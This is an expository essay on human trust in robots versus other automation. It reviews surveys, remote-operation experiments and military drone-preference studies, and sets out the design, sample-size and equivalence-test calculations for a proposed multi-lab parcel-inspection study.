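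Public surveys are much larger but measure preference rather than trust. A survey commissioned by the automation company Hexagon covered 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries in October and November 2025. According to Food Logistics' *Robots Welcome in Warehouses and Factories, Not Hospitals or Schools*, 28% preferred machine-like robots and 22% preferred human-like ones, "suggesting that trust is built through function, not appearance". The figures don't support that conclusion, because half the respondents chose neither kind and people can prefer the look of one robot while trusting another just as much.

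Preferences depended far more on the job. Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) reports that 68% of adults would prefer a robot for heavy lifting but only 12% would choose one for caregiving. If people picture a forklift for lifting and a humanoid for caregiving, the gap partly reflects form, but the survey can't separate the effect of form from that of the job. The survey defined a robot as a machine that can carry out tasks on its own or with human guidance (The Cleanzine, 2026). That definition covers most automation, so respondents may also have pictured very different machines from one another. Some may have been thinking of a chatbot, since half of adults preferred a robot for looking up information.

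General questions about trust can also suggest a different level of trust than specific ones. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants broadly agreed that professionally supervised robots are safe enough for construction work but were less sure that "Robots can be trusted". Neither answer shows whether participants would feel differently about a crane with an automatic controller.

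Factories that use humanoids alongside older machines could provide better evidence. Researchers could ask workers on one assembly line how much they trust a humanoid and a fixed arm that load the same parts, in the first week and again after several months, and record each machine's error rate. Adding a wheeled robot with similar arms but no head or legs would help show how much of any difference came from the human shape.

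## Testing distance between the person and the robot's action

The third feature Hancock and colleagues named in 2011 was that robots often act at a distance. They did not define the phrase, and it fits two people in opposite positions. Suppose a robot is lifting rubble off someone trapped in a collapsed building while its operator watches a video feed 200 metres away. The operator is far from the robot's actions, while the trapped person is centimetres from them but far from the operator.

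Distance should affect the operator's trust differently from the trapped person's. If a slab slips, the operator is unhurt and may not notice, but can still stop the robot. The trapped person notices at once and may die, but can't stop the robot. At a distance, the operator has less information, so her trust is less accurate. The trapped person may become more wary, because whoever controls the robot has a poor view and shares none of the danger.

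### An operator with a poor view

People decide how much to trust a machine largely by watching what it does. A remote operator sees the results late, and only those in the camera's view. Suppose a robot inspects 100 pipe joints and misjudges 20, but the video is too blurred to reveal 10 of the mistakes. An operator who trusts any machine in proportion to its apparent successes will trust this one as if it had judged 90 joints correctly, when it judged only 80 correctly.

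Operators can also trust a robot too little. An operator who distrusts a robot's automatic mode will steer by hand, and so never see the automatic mode work well. An operator with a poor view of what the robot does is therefore likely to trust it either too much or too little.

High trust can further worsen an operator's view of what a robot is doing. Hancock and colleagues point out that someone who trusts a robot a great deal may ignore it for long periods and then struggle to regain situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening around the robot. The operator then misses errors that should have lowered her trust.

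Desai, Stubbs, Steinfeld and Yanco (2009) described an expert who kept a failing robot on full autonomy, unable to see that it was colliding with things. Inexperience can't explain this. The expert may have trusted the robot too much, or may have expected steering by hand with the same poor view to go even worse.

### Steering past labelled boxes

*Methods for Developing Trust Models for Intelligent Systems* (Yanco, Desai and colleagues, 2016) describes a later series of experiments by Desai and colleagues on remote operators. Participants used a gamepad and a camera feed to take a robot along a hallway containing five boxes, with labels that indicated whether to go left, go right or turn round. In the fully autonomous mode, the robot ignored the participant's steering. In the other mode, it suggested a direction, which the participant could easily override. Participants could switch modes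 at any time.

They also had to look for labels on the walls that represented disaster victims. They could earn up to $30, of which $20 depended on speed and accuracy, so a robot that went the wrong way could cost them money.

The researchers told participants that the robot found its way by reading barcodes on the boxes and might misread some. It actually followed a preset route, which let the researchers decide when it would pass a box on the wrong side. After a first run without failures, each person did four more runs. The robot's reliability either stayed high throughout or dropped for part of the course.

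Participants filled in trust questionnaires, including Jian's scale, after every run. Lewis and colleagues report that in the first experiment, trust fell most when the unreliable stretch came in the middle or at the end. In later experiments, participants also indicated every 25 seconds whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The researchers plotted these answers over the run and used the area under the curve as a second measure of trust. Yanco and colleagues conclude that early failures lower trust more immediately and hinder its recovery.

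These seemingly conflicting results could both occur if people react to every failure in the same way. Suppose trust starts at 80 out of 100, falls by 30 points in an unreliable quarter of the run, and then recovers by 10 in each reliable quarter.

| When the robot is unreliable | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd quarter | 80 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
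| 3rd quarter | 80 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 67.5 |
| 4th quarter | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 72.5 |

A questionnaire at the end would record 70, 60 and 50, so the late failure would look worst, because the robot has had no time to regain trust. If trust is averaged over the run, the early failure looks worst, because trust stays low for longer. The first experiment therefore doesn't show that late failures inherently do more damage. Lee and Moray also saw trust recover slowly in operators of a simulated plant, so slow recovery isn't specific to robots.

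### More trust with less information

In another experiment, the researchers changed the display so that participants had less situation awareness. Yanco and colleagues report that participants then trusted the robot more and used its autonomous mode more, but rated its performance lower, even though it had not changed significantly. The researchers had not expected trust to rise. They suspect that participants relied on the robot more because steering it themselves had become harder, and that this reliance raised their trust.

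This result fits the case of the expert, and it comes closer than the other experiments to isolating one effect of distance. However, the researchers compared it with an earlier experiment rather than a group tested at the same time, so the participants may have differed in other ways. Everyone also worked through a camera, so the result concerns better and worse remote views, with no comparison to people standing beside the robot.

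The experiments also did not reproduce the expert's problem of invisible collisions, because the robot never hit anything in autonomous mode. Its errors were wrong turns, which participants could catch by reading the labels themselves.

If missing information distorts trust, supplying some of it should help. In a further experiment, the display showed how confident the robot was in its sensor readings. Participants made fewer wrong turns and chose better between the modes, but their workload rose and their trust did not increase. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports the opposite finding, that status feedback can improve trust. Participants' choices are a better measure of success here than their average trust, because accurate feedback should lower trust when the robot is failing and raise it when the robot is working, and the two changes could cancel out.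 Yanco, in *Designing Robots for Humans*, recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing.

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that trust was more strongly related to participants' own actions than to the robot's performance. Distance could explain this, because operators know at once which button they have pressed but have to work out from a screen what the robot did. Equally, people who already distrusted the robot may have acted differently.

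Yanco and colleagues found no direct correlation between trust and how participants divided control between themselves and the robot. They call this a primary difference from research on automation, where they say such a correlation always appears.

Their experiments can't support that claim because participants used only the robot. The task also required heavy use of the autonomous mode, so even people who distrusted it had good reason to switch it on. Findings on other automation are also less consistent than "always" implies. Lewis and colleagues describe a study in which people used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, but a later study with a higher level of automation did not get similar results.

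### A pilot on board or a pilot far away

Much of the evidence about people affected by a robot's actions comes from the US military. Joint terminal attack controllers direct air strikes from the ground, sometimes against enemies very close to their own side. Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, describe a survey of about 450 controllers and joint fires observers, who supply controllers with information about targets. The survey ran from 2014 to early 2015 and asked whether respondents would prefer drones or aircraft with a pilot on board in various scenarios. Macdonald and Schneider published an academic article on the research, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, in 2019.

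Two replies quote figures from a 2017 article in *Foreign Affairs*. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost 90% of respondents preferred manned aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) reports that 63% preferred them in scenarios that were dangerous for both the aircrew and the troops.

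Macdonald and Schneider define trust as willingness to use an aircraft for a mission, and confidence as the belief that it can complete the mission. By Lee and See's definition, willingness to use a machine is closer to reliance than to trust. As with the Hexagon survey, a preference for one option also doesn't measure how much people trust either.

The two kinds of aircraft differed in speed, sensors, weapons and crew training, as well as in where the pilot sat. Anderson and colleagues cite Air Force data showing that since 2001, Predator drones had received less than 4% as much training time per flight hour as fighters. A controller could reasonably prefer the fighter for that reason alone.

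One interview question came much closer to varying only distance. Macdonald and Schneider asked controllers whether they would rather have support from ten remotely piloted A-10s or one A-10 with a pilot on board, and the controllers chose the single aircraft with the onboard pilot. The A-10 is an attack aircraft popular with ground troops, and Askonas and Howard object that the question appealed to this attachment. But both options were A-10s, so fondness for the aircraft can't be the whole explanation. Askonas and Howard make a better objection when they compare the question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 to choose between one horse and ten horseless carriages. Controllers had never worked with a remotely piloted A-10 and may have doubted that it would perform as well.

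Macdonald and Schneider attribute this to controllers wanting pilots with "skin in the game". That would be trust in the pilot's intentions as well as ability, which matches the prediction for the trapped person in the collapsed building. Askonas and Howard see shared danger as a disadvantage, because a pilot on board might have to leave when a remote pilot could ignore the risk to the aircraft and stay. They also note that US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had suffered only one documented friendly-fire incident from a drone, compared with dozens from manned aircraft. There were more manned aircraft, however, so the counts alone don't establish which was safer per strike.

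Askonas and Howard think the preference mainly reflected unfamiliarity with drones. If so, it should be weaker among controllers who had used them more. On average, respondents had directed drones in 20% of their controls. Those above that average preferred drones slightly more often (p = 0.308), and the preference for drones doubled among controllers who had more contact than average with drone pilots (p = 0.11). Both differences fit the explanation, but neither was statistically significant.

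Anderson and colleagues, who include several drone pilots, also criticise the sample. It included joint fires observers, who are not certified to direct strikes. The researchers recruited participants by asking respondents to suggest others, which tends to bring in friends with similar views. Respondents' experience of drones may have been out of date by 2018.

They then compared the survey with combat records. During the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70% of strikes by Reaper drones were close enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk of injury, and some were within 25 metres. So controllers were using drones in the kind of situation where almost 90% of respondents had preferred manned aircraft.

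The controllers' choices in the records may have had little to do with trust. Anderson and colleagues explain that the smallest bombs fighters typically carry could kill friendly troops at such short range, while the Reaper's missile has a relatively small warhead. Someone who distrusts remote pilots might still choose the Reaper for its smaller explosion. The records therefore don't necessarily contradict the survey, because what people use when weapons differ may not be what they would prefer if they had a free choice.

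Neither shows whether people trust robots differently from decision aids. As Anderson and colleagues point out, the controller talks to a human pilot in both cases, and the drone's pilot is just somewhere else. The survey compares remote with onboard human control. Extending it to robots would require a third option in which the aircraft flew itself. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a later study, mainly about autonomy, that moved in this direction. It found that US service members can be sceptical of working alongside AI-enhanced military technology, depending on technical, operational and oversight considerations.

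### The honoured robot and the unused one

Distance could also explain the two military accounts in the 2011 article. The bomb disposal unit that gave medals to its robot, Sgt. Talon, benefited mainly from distance, because the robot could approach bombs in its members' place. Soldiers working near the armed robot SWORD would have been close to a gun that might move unexpectedly. If so, both groups responded sensibly to their own risk, and the robots' bodies need not have affected their responses.

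The two accounts contain too little information to test it. Hancock and colleagues took the first from a 2007 work by Garreau and the second from a 2010 paper by Ogreten, Lackey and Nicholson, and they give no trust ratings for either robot. Non-use alone wouldn't show that soldiers distrusted SWORD, since commanders can keep a weapon out of action whatever the soldiers think of it.

### Remote action without a robot

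Distance does not reliably separate robots from other machines. A robot vacuum cleaner works near its owner, while a program that pays an invoice into a foreign bank account acts at a distance, as does an engineer who opens a valve from a control room. Some of the research on automation already involved remote action. Operators in process-control experiments saw a simulated plant only through a display, and Daly's participants directed aircraft from a console.

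If distance affects trust by delaying and limiting information, it should affect trust in a remotely operated valve in the same way. Robots could still differ in the kind of information their operators get. The designers of a chemical plant know where the pipes are and can put a pressure gauge wherever a fault is likely. Nobody can fit gauges throughout a collapsed building before a robot enters it, so the operator depends on the robot's own sensors. Operators may therefore miss a remote robot's errors more often than a remote plant's. This would create an overall difference in how well people calibrate their trust, but the difference should disappear if both operators had equally good information.

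None of these studies varied distance alone. Experimenters could do this by having people supervise a valve-turning robot through the same video feed, whether the robot was in the next room or in another city. The delay, the picture and the robot's errors would be identical, and nobody would be in danger. If trust differed, the cause would be people's beliefs about distance. Experimenters could then add a one-second delay or cover part of the picture to test how much the loss of information matters. Repeating the experiment with motorised valves that turn themselves, using the same cameras and the same failures, would show whether either effect is larger for a robot.

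## Designing a study that could settle the question

The experiments proposed so far would each test one feature of robots, so they couldn't show whether the features interact, for example whether movement affects trust only when a robot looks human. One larger study could test movement, form and distance together and compare the robots with a decision aid, as long as every machine gives the same advice on the same task.

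### Sorting parcels

Participants could act as parcel inspectors. An X-ray image of a parcel appears on a screen for a few seconds, and the participant decides whether staff should open it. A machine then gives advice, the participant makes a final decision, and a conveyor sends the parcel on or sets it aside. The screen then shows what was inside, and participants earn a small sum for each correct decision. Participants know that all the machines get their information from the same fixed scanner.

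The decision aid is a panel with a loudspeaker and two lamps, red for "open" and green for "pass". Each robot stands beside an identical panel, plays the same recordings as the aid and lights a lamp by pressing a button with a short arm. Without the arm, a robot would do nothing physical, so it would just be a decision aid in a robot's shell. The aid and the robots wait the same length of time before answering.

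The machines are right 80% of the time. If people alone are right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the machine's, the two will disagree about 38% of the parcels. The machine will be right in 63% of those disagreements. Researchers can measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which people switch to the machine's answer. A session of 60 parcels gives about 23 disagreements per person.

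### Eight robot groups and two aid groups

A robot can drive a short loop before each answer or stay still, have a human-like or a plain covering, and give advice that takes effect nearby or far away. Combining these options produces eight robot groups. The decision aid has only two groups, one for each distance, because an aid that drove around the room would be a robot, so researchers can't test whether movement matters more for robots than for aids. They could test whether looks matter more for robots by adding two groups whose aid has a face.

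All eight robots are in the room with the participant, since showing some of them on a screen would also change their physical presence. Only the conveyor's location differs. It is either behind a partition or in another city, and everyone watches it through the same video feed. This tests how distance affects someone in the operator's position. It does not test how people respond to a nearby robot that someone else controls from far away.

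| To test the effect of | Compare |
|---|---|
| A robot's body | Still, plain robots with decision aids |
| Movement | All moving robots with all still ones |
| Human-like looks | All human-like robots with all plain ones |
| Distance | All robots with a distant conveyor with all those with a nearby one |

### Errors and sessions

Each session includes 12 errors (six missed dangers and six false alarms) at the same points for every group. The timing matters because trust tends to fall most after the first failure, according to work cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on robot failures. The first ten parcels are free of errors, so a rating after the tenth records trust before any failure. Later ratings show how far trust falls and how fast it recovers.

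The errors come at different points in each session, because people can learn a fixed pattern. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* describes professional dancers who gradually came to trust an unpredictable robot as they got better at anticipating it.

Participants in the parcel study come back once a week for four weeks, which gives any gap in trust that comes from novelty or reputation time to close. In another study cited in the same paper, people's trust in a NAO robot rose over several sessions although the robot's error rate stayed constant. Finding out whether such a rise is specific to robots requires a comparison with decision aids, so the parcel study includes both.

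If reliability stayed at 80% throughout, people could trust both machines equally even if they gave the robot's record half as much weight, as in the invented example near the start, and the study would miss the difference. A fifth session therefore changes reliability to 60% for half of each group and to 95% for the rest. If people give the robot's record less weight, their trust in it will change less than their trust in the other machine.

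Sorting parcels gives people little reason to question a machine's intentions, so at the end of the fifth session the machine promises to warn the participant before an especially costly parcel, and then doesn't. Participants who see only a malfunction should rate the machine as less competent, while those who feel deceived should also rate it as less honest. The broken promise comes last so that it can't affect the other results.

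### How many people

Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% and use a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square of their sum, calculated before rounding, is 7.85. To detect a *d* of 0.2, about the pooled effect of a robot's appearance on trust, each group needs 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.04 = 392.5 people, rounded up to 393.

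A main effect is the average effect of one feature across all versions of the others. Everyone in the eight robot groups helps to test movement, looks and distance at the same time, so the total is:

N = 4 × 7.85 ÷ d² = 785 for d = 0.2

An interaction is a difference between two differences, such as the effect of movement on human-like robots minus its effect on plain ones. As *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is twice that of a main effect. Halving the error takes four times as many people:

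N = 16 × 7.85 ÷ d² = 3,140 for d = 0.2

If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the study needs 12,560 people, 16 times as many as the main effect needs. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out that the likely size of an interaction depends on its shape. If movement lowers trust in human-like robots by 0.4 and has no effect on trust in plain ones, the interaction is 0.4 and 785 people are enough. If movement lowers trust by 0.4 in human-like robots and by 0.2 in plain ones, the interaction is 0.2 and the study needs 3,140 people.

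These formulas are for detecting a difference. Supporting the claim that there is none takes an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method. The researcher tests whether the difference is above a lower bound and, separately, whether it is below an upper one. Both tests have to succeed. With bounds of plus and minus Δ, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ Δ²

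The 1.645 is lower than 1.96 because each test is one-sided. The 1.28 is higher than 0.84 because chance can push the estimate too close to either bound. For bounds of 0.2, the unrounded result is 428.2, so each group needs 429 people. This assumes the true difference is exactly zero. If it is 0.05, which is still negligible, the chance of passing falls from 80% to about 69%.

A reasonable size for the parcel study is 216 people in each of the ten groups, or 2,160 in all. That gives 432 people with still, plain robots and 432 with decision aids, just enough for the equivalence test. The study could reliably detect main effects of about 0.13 among the robots, but only interactions of 0.27 or more. To detect interactions of 0.2, it would need 393 people in each robot group.

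The study would need far fewer participants if each person used both a robot and an aid. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, 215 people would be enough, instead of 858. But someone who has just rated a robot will probably guess what the study is about, and may blame the aid for the robot's mistakes. This design is better suited to a follow-up, with half the participants starting with the robot and half with the aid.

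### What smaller studies can detect

The same reasoning shows what existing experiments could have found. When two groups differ in size, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is:

d = 2.80 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The comparison of an industrial robot with its virtual twin had groups of 61 and 39, so the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 2.80 × 0.205 = 0.57. It could easily have missed a medium-sized effect of 0.5. It also could not have passed an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.2, even if the two averages had been identical. Passing requires the 90% confidence interval to lie within the bounds, and with so few people the interval extends about 0.34 either side of the estimate.

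Many studies are smaller still. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of whether findings in human-robot interaction can be replicated, lists four meta-analyses in which the median study had between 21 and 37 participants. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) observed that most papers at recent conferences in the field reported no power analysis. A power analysis also helps little if it assumes a large effect. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), the researchers expected a medium-to-large effect, calculated that they needed 27 people and recruited 32. That sample was large enough to detect the effect they assumed, but it would usually miss the small effects that seem likely for trust.

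Small studies also produce false or exaggerated findings, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample. *Crisis Ahead?* describes how Ullman and colleagues came to doubt one of their own trust studies, a 42-person experiment, and repeated it with 140, 200 and 396 people. All three attempts failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the researchers concluded that their main finding had been a false positive.

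### Choosing the bound

No study can show that a difference is exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how small a difference must be to count as negligible. Lakens prefers to base this bound on theory or on costs and benefits. When neither is possible, he suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample could detect. With 100 people per group, that would be about 0.4. This bound reflects the study's limits, but it would be far too wide for the parcel study, because the average effects of a robot's looks may be half that size.

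A better approach is to express the bound as a change in reliability. In the earlier hypothetical example, trust rose by half a point on a 100-point scale for each percentage point of reliability, and scores had a standard deviation of 15. A *d* of 0.2 is then 3 points of trust, or 6 percentage points of reliability. Passing the test would mean that people treat a robot that is right 80% of the time as if it were right between 74% and 86% of the time. A warehouse manager might accept that difference, but someone choosing machines to check medicines might tolerate only 3 percentage points, which halves the bound to 0.1 and requires 1,713 people per group. The fifth session would measure how much trust actually depends on reliability, and a pilot study could estimate this beforehand.

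A difference can be statistically significant, statistically equivalent to zero, both or neither. The invented results below use equivalence bounds of 0.2 and the group sizes in the parcel study.

| Comparison | Estimated *d* | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within the bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body (432 v 432) | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | No | Yes |
| Body (432 v 432) | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.22 | No | No |
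| Body (432 v 432) | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.36 | Yes | No |
| Movement (864 v 864) | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 | Yes | Yes |

An estimate of 0.11 is inconclusive about the effect of having a body. The groups compared for movement are twice as large, so the same estimate there shows a real difference, but one too small to matter.

Equivalence tests also work on pooled studies. Esterwood and colleagues judged virtual robots to be viable substitutes for physical ones because they found no significant differences between the two. A *d* of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, and even their most precise interval, for anthropomorphism, extends below −0.1 and above 0.1. Their results therefore don't show that virtual and physical robots are equivalent by this standard.

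### Several robots and tasks

A study that used only Pepper robots and one brand of panel would show only how trust in Pepper differs from trust in that panel. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that an experiment with one example of each category has a "functional sample size" of one, however many people take part. They describe contradictory studies of whether jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults, most of which used a single child and a single adult. When Wells and colleagues tested 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

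The problem mainly affects the comparison between robots and aids, because no model can be both. Wells and Windschitl note that an example can't bias a comparison if it appears in every condition. The parcel study can use each robot model in all eight versions, so a likeable model raises the scores of moving and still robots alike.

If average trust varies between robot models, and between aids, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the scale of *d*, comparing one robot with one aid has a standard error of 0.28 from the choice of models alone. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce this error, but using six of each would reduce it to 0.12. To show equivalence within 0.2 for robots and aids in general, a study would need about 18 of each, even with unlimited participants.

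In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that researchers should worry less about such averages. He and his colleagues think that five to ten examples are often enough, if researchers choose them to rule out other explanations and then plot the result for each one. He reanalysed an experiment in which students chose partners for a task from photographs. For the Black people in the photographs, an expansive pose made almost no difference on average (23% against 22%). Yet students chose one man 47% of the time when his pose was constricted and 13% when it was expansive, and about half of the differences for individual people were significant.

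For the parcel study, six robot models and six aids are a workable compromise. The models should differ in features such as size, maker and fame, so that no single alternative explanation fits them all. The equivalence test applies only to these models, and any claim about robots in general depends on how consistent the results are across them. Each model would have 288 participants across its eight versions, so the estimated effect of movement for each model would be uncertain by about 0.23 either way. Researchers should expect the estimates to vary that much by chance before they look for reasons why one model differs.

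The study could use more than one task, since people may trust machines differently with parcels than with medicines. Half the participants could inspect X-rays of welded pipe joints instead, with the same number of errors in the same order.

### Sharing the work

Twelve laboratories could each test 180 people with one robot model, one aid and one task, with every robot model used in both tasks across the laboratories. Each laboratory would have to run all ten groups, because otherwise a difference between the people of two cities could be mistaken for a difference between machines. At five sessions per person, each laboratory would run 900 sessions, which would take about 113 working days at eight sessions a day.

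Researchers have run smaller projects of this kind. In *A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot* (2020), Strait, Lier and colleagues repeated an experiment on how people work alongside a robot. *Crisis Ahead?* reports that the sites were in Germany, the United States and Mexico and had 47, 51 and 72 participants. Two sites lost data, so a hypothesis about how people saw the robot could not be tested at every site. The IEEE RO-MAN workshop page *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes a larger "Many Robots" project and suggests choosing studies for what the field would learn from repeating them. A study of whether people trust robots differently from other automation would be a good candidate.

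Making twelve sets of equipment behave alike may be harder than finding participants. Riek, Gunes and colleagues cite a check of 800 papers from a 2017 robotics conference. Only 16 referred to source code that the checkers could build and run, and 15 of those needed extensive extra work. The laboratories would need shared software, recordings and error schedules, and a common format for describing what they did. *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, proposes one such format.

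Using virtual reality would cut the cost, but participants wouldn't share a room with a robot, and a realistic encounter still wouldn't be guaranteed. *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of social robots in virtual, augmented or mixed reality. In 15 of them, participants did not interact with the robot at all.

### Risk and reliability as routes to distrust

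If people trust moving robots less because they fear a collision, perceived danger is part of how movement affects trust. Researchers often ask people how dangerous a machine feels and then statistically adjust the results for their answers. This removes the part of the effect that works through perceived danger, so movement may seem not to matter when it does. The adjustment can also mislead because people who distrust a robot for some other reason may call it dangerous too.

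It is better to vary the danger. Half of each group, including the groups using decision aids, sits behind the strong, clear screen described earlier. If movement lowers trust by 0.35 without the screen and by 0.05 behind it, then 0.30 of the total 0.35 effect works through danger. Asking people how safe they felt is still useful for checking that the screen reassured them.

Beliefs about reliability could also explain a gap in trust. At the end of each session, participants estimate how many of the 60 parcels the machine got right. The true number is always 48 in the first four weeks. If people guess 42 for the robots and 48 for the aids, they may trust the robots less only because they misremember how well the robots did. To test this, half the participants in each group could see a running score. If the gap in trust disappears for them, it came from a mistaken belief about performance.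 This test is weaker than the one for danger because it uses only the 864 people with a still, plain robot or an aid. It could reliably detect a change in the gap only if the change was about 0.38 or larger.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A study this complicated has many chances to find an effect that isn't real. *Crisis Ahead?* calculates that five tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. The usual protection is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data.

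The parcel study's main tests would be the four comparisons of body, movement, looks and distance, using trust ratings from the fourth session. Dividing the 5% significance level among the four tests raises the number of people needed to detect a given difference by 42%. With 2,160 people, the smallest effects the study could detect would be about 0.16 for movement, looks and distance, and 0.23 for the body. A claim that all four differences are negligible doesn't require dividing the significance level, because all four equivalence tests have to pass. If there are no differences, the chance that all four pass is roughly three in four.

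The researchers also need to specify the bound, what they will do if the questionnaire fails the test of measurement invariance, and which sessions they will exclude. Exclusions matter more than they may seem to, as they did in the experiment with the robot Misty. If people who distrust the robots drop out, trust in the robots will appear to rise every week, so the researchers should compare dropout between groups and recruit extra people at the start.

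The table below matches possible results to the conclusions they would support, and it should also be part of the preregistration. More than one conclusion can be right, since people might both fear moving robots and see them as having intentions.

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All four differences are within the bounds, trust falls and recovers alike after errors, and robots and aids respond alike to the change in reliability and the broken promise | No difference large enough to matter, for these machines and tasks |
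| Moving robots score lower without the screen but within the bounds of still ones behind it | A difference due to risk |
| Robots score lower than aids at first, but the gap closes over the weeks or when people see the running score | A difference due to beliefs about reliability |
| One feature changes trust behind the screen and with the running score, in most robot models and both tasks, while still, plain robots match the aids | A difference due to that feature |
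| Still, plain robots differ from the aids in the fourth week, behind the screen and with the running score | A difference due to the body itself |
| Robots and aids match at 80% reliability but separate at 60% and 95% | A difference in how much a machine's record counts |
| Honesty and goodwill form a separate factor for robots but not for aids, or most people reject those items only for aids, and the broken promise lowers moral trust only in robots | A difference in kind |
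| The intervals include both zero and one of the bounds | No verdict without more people or more models |
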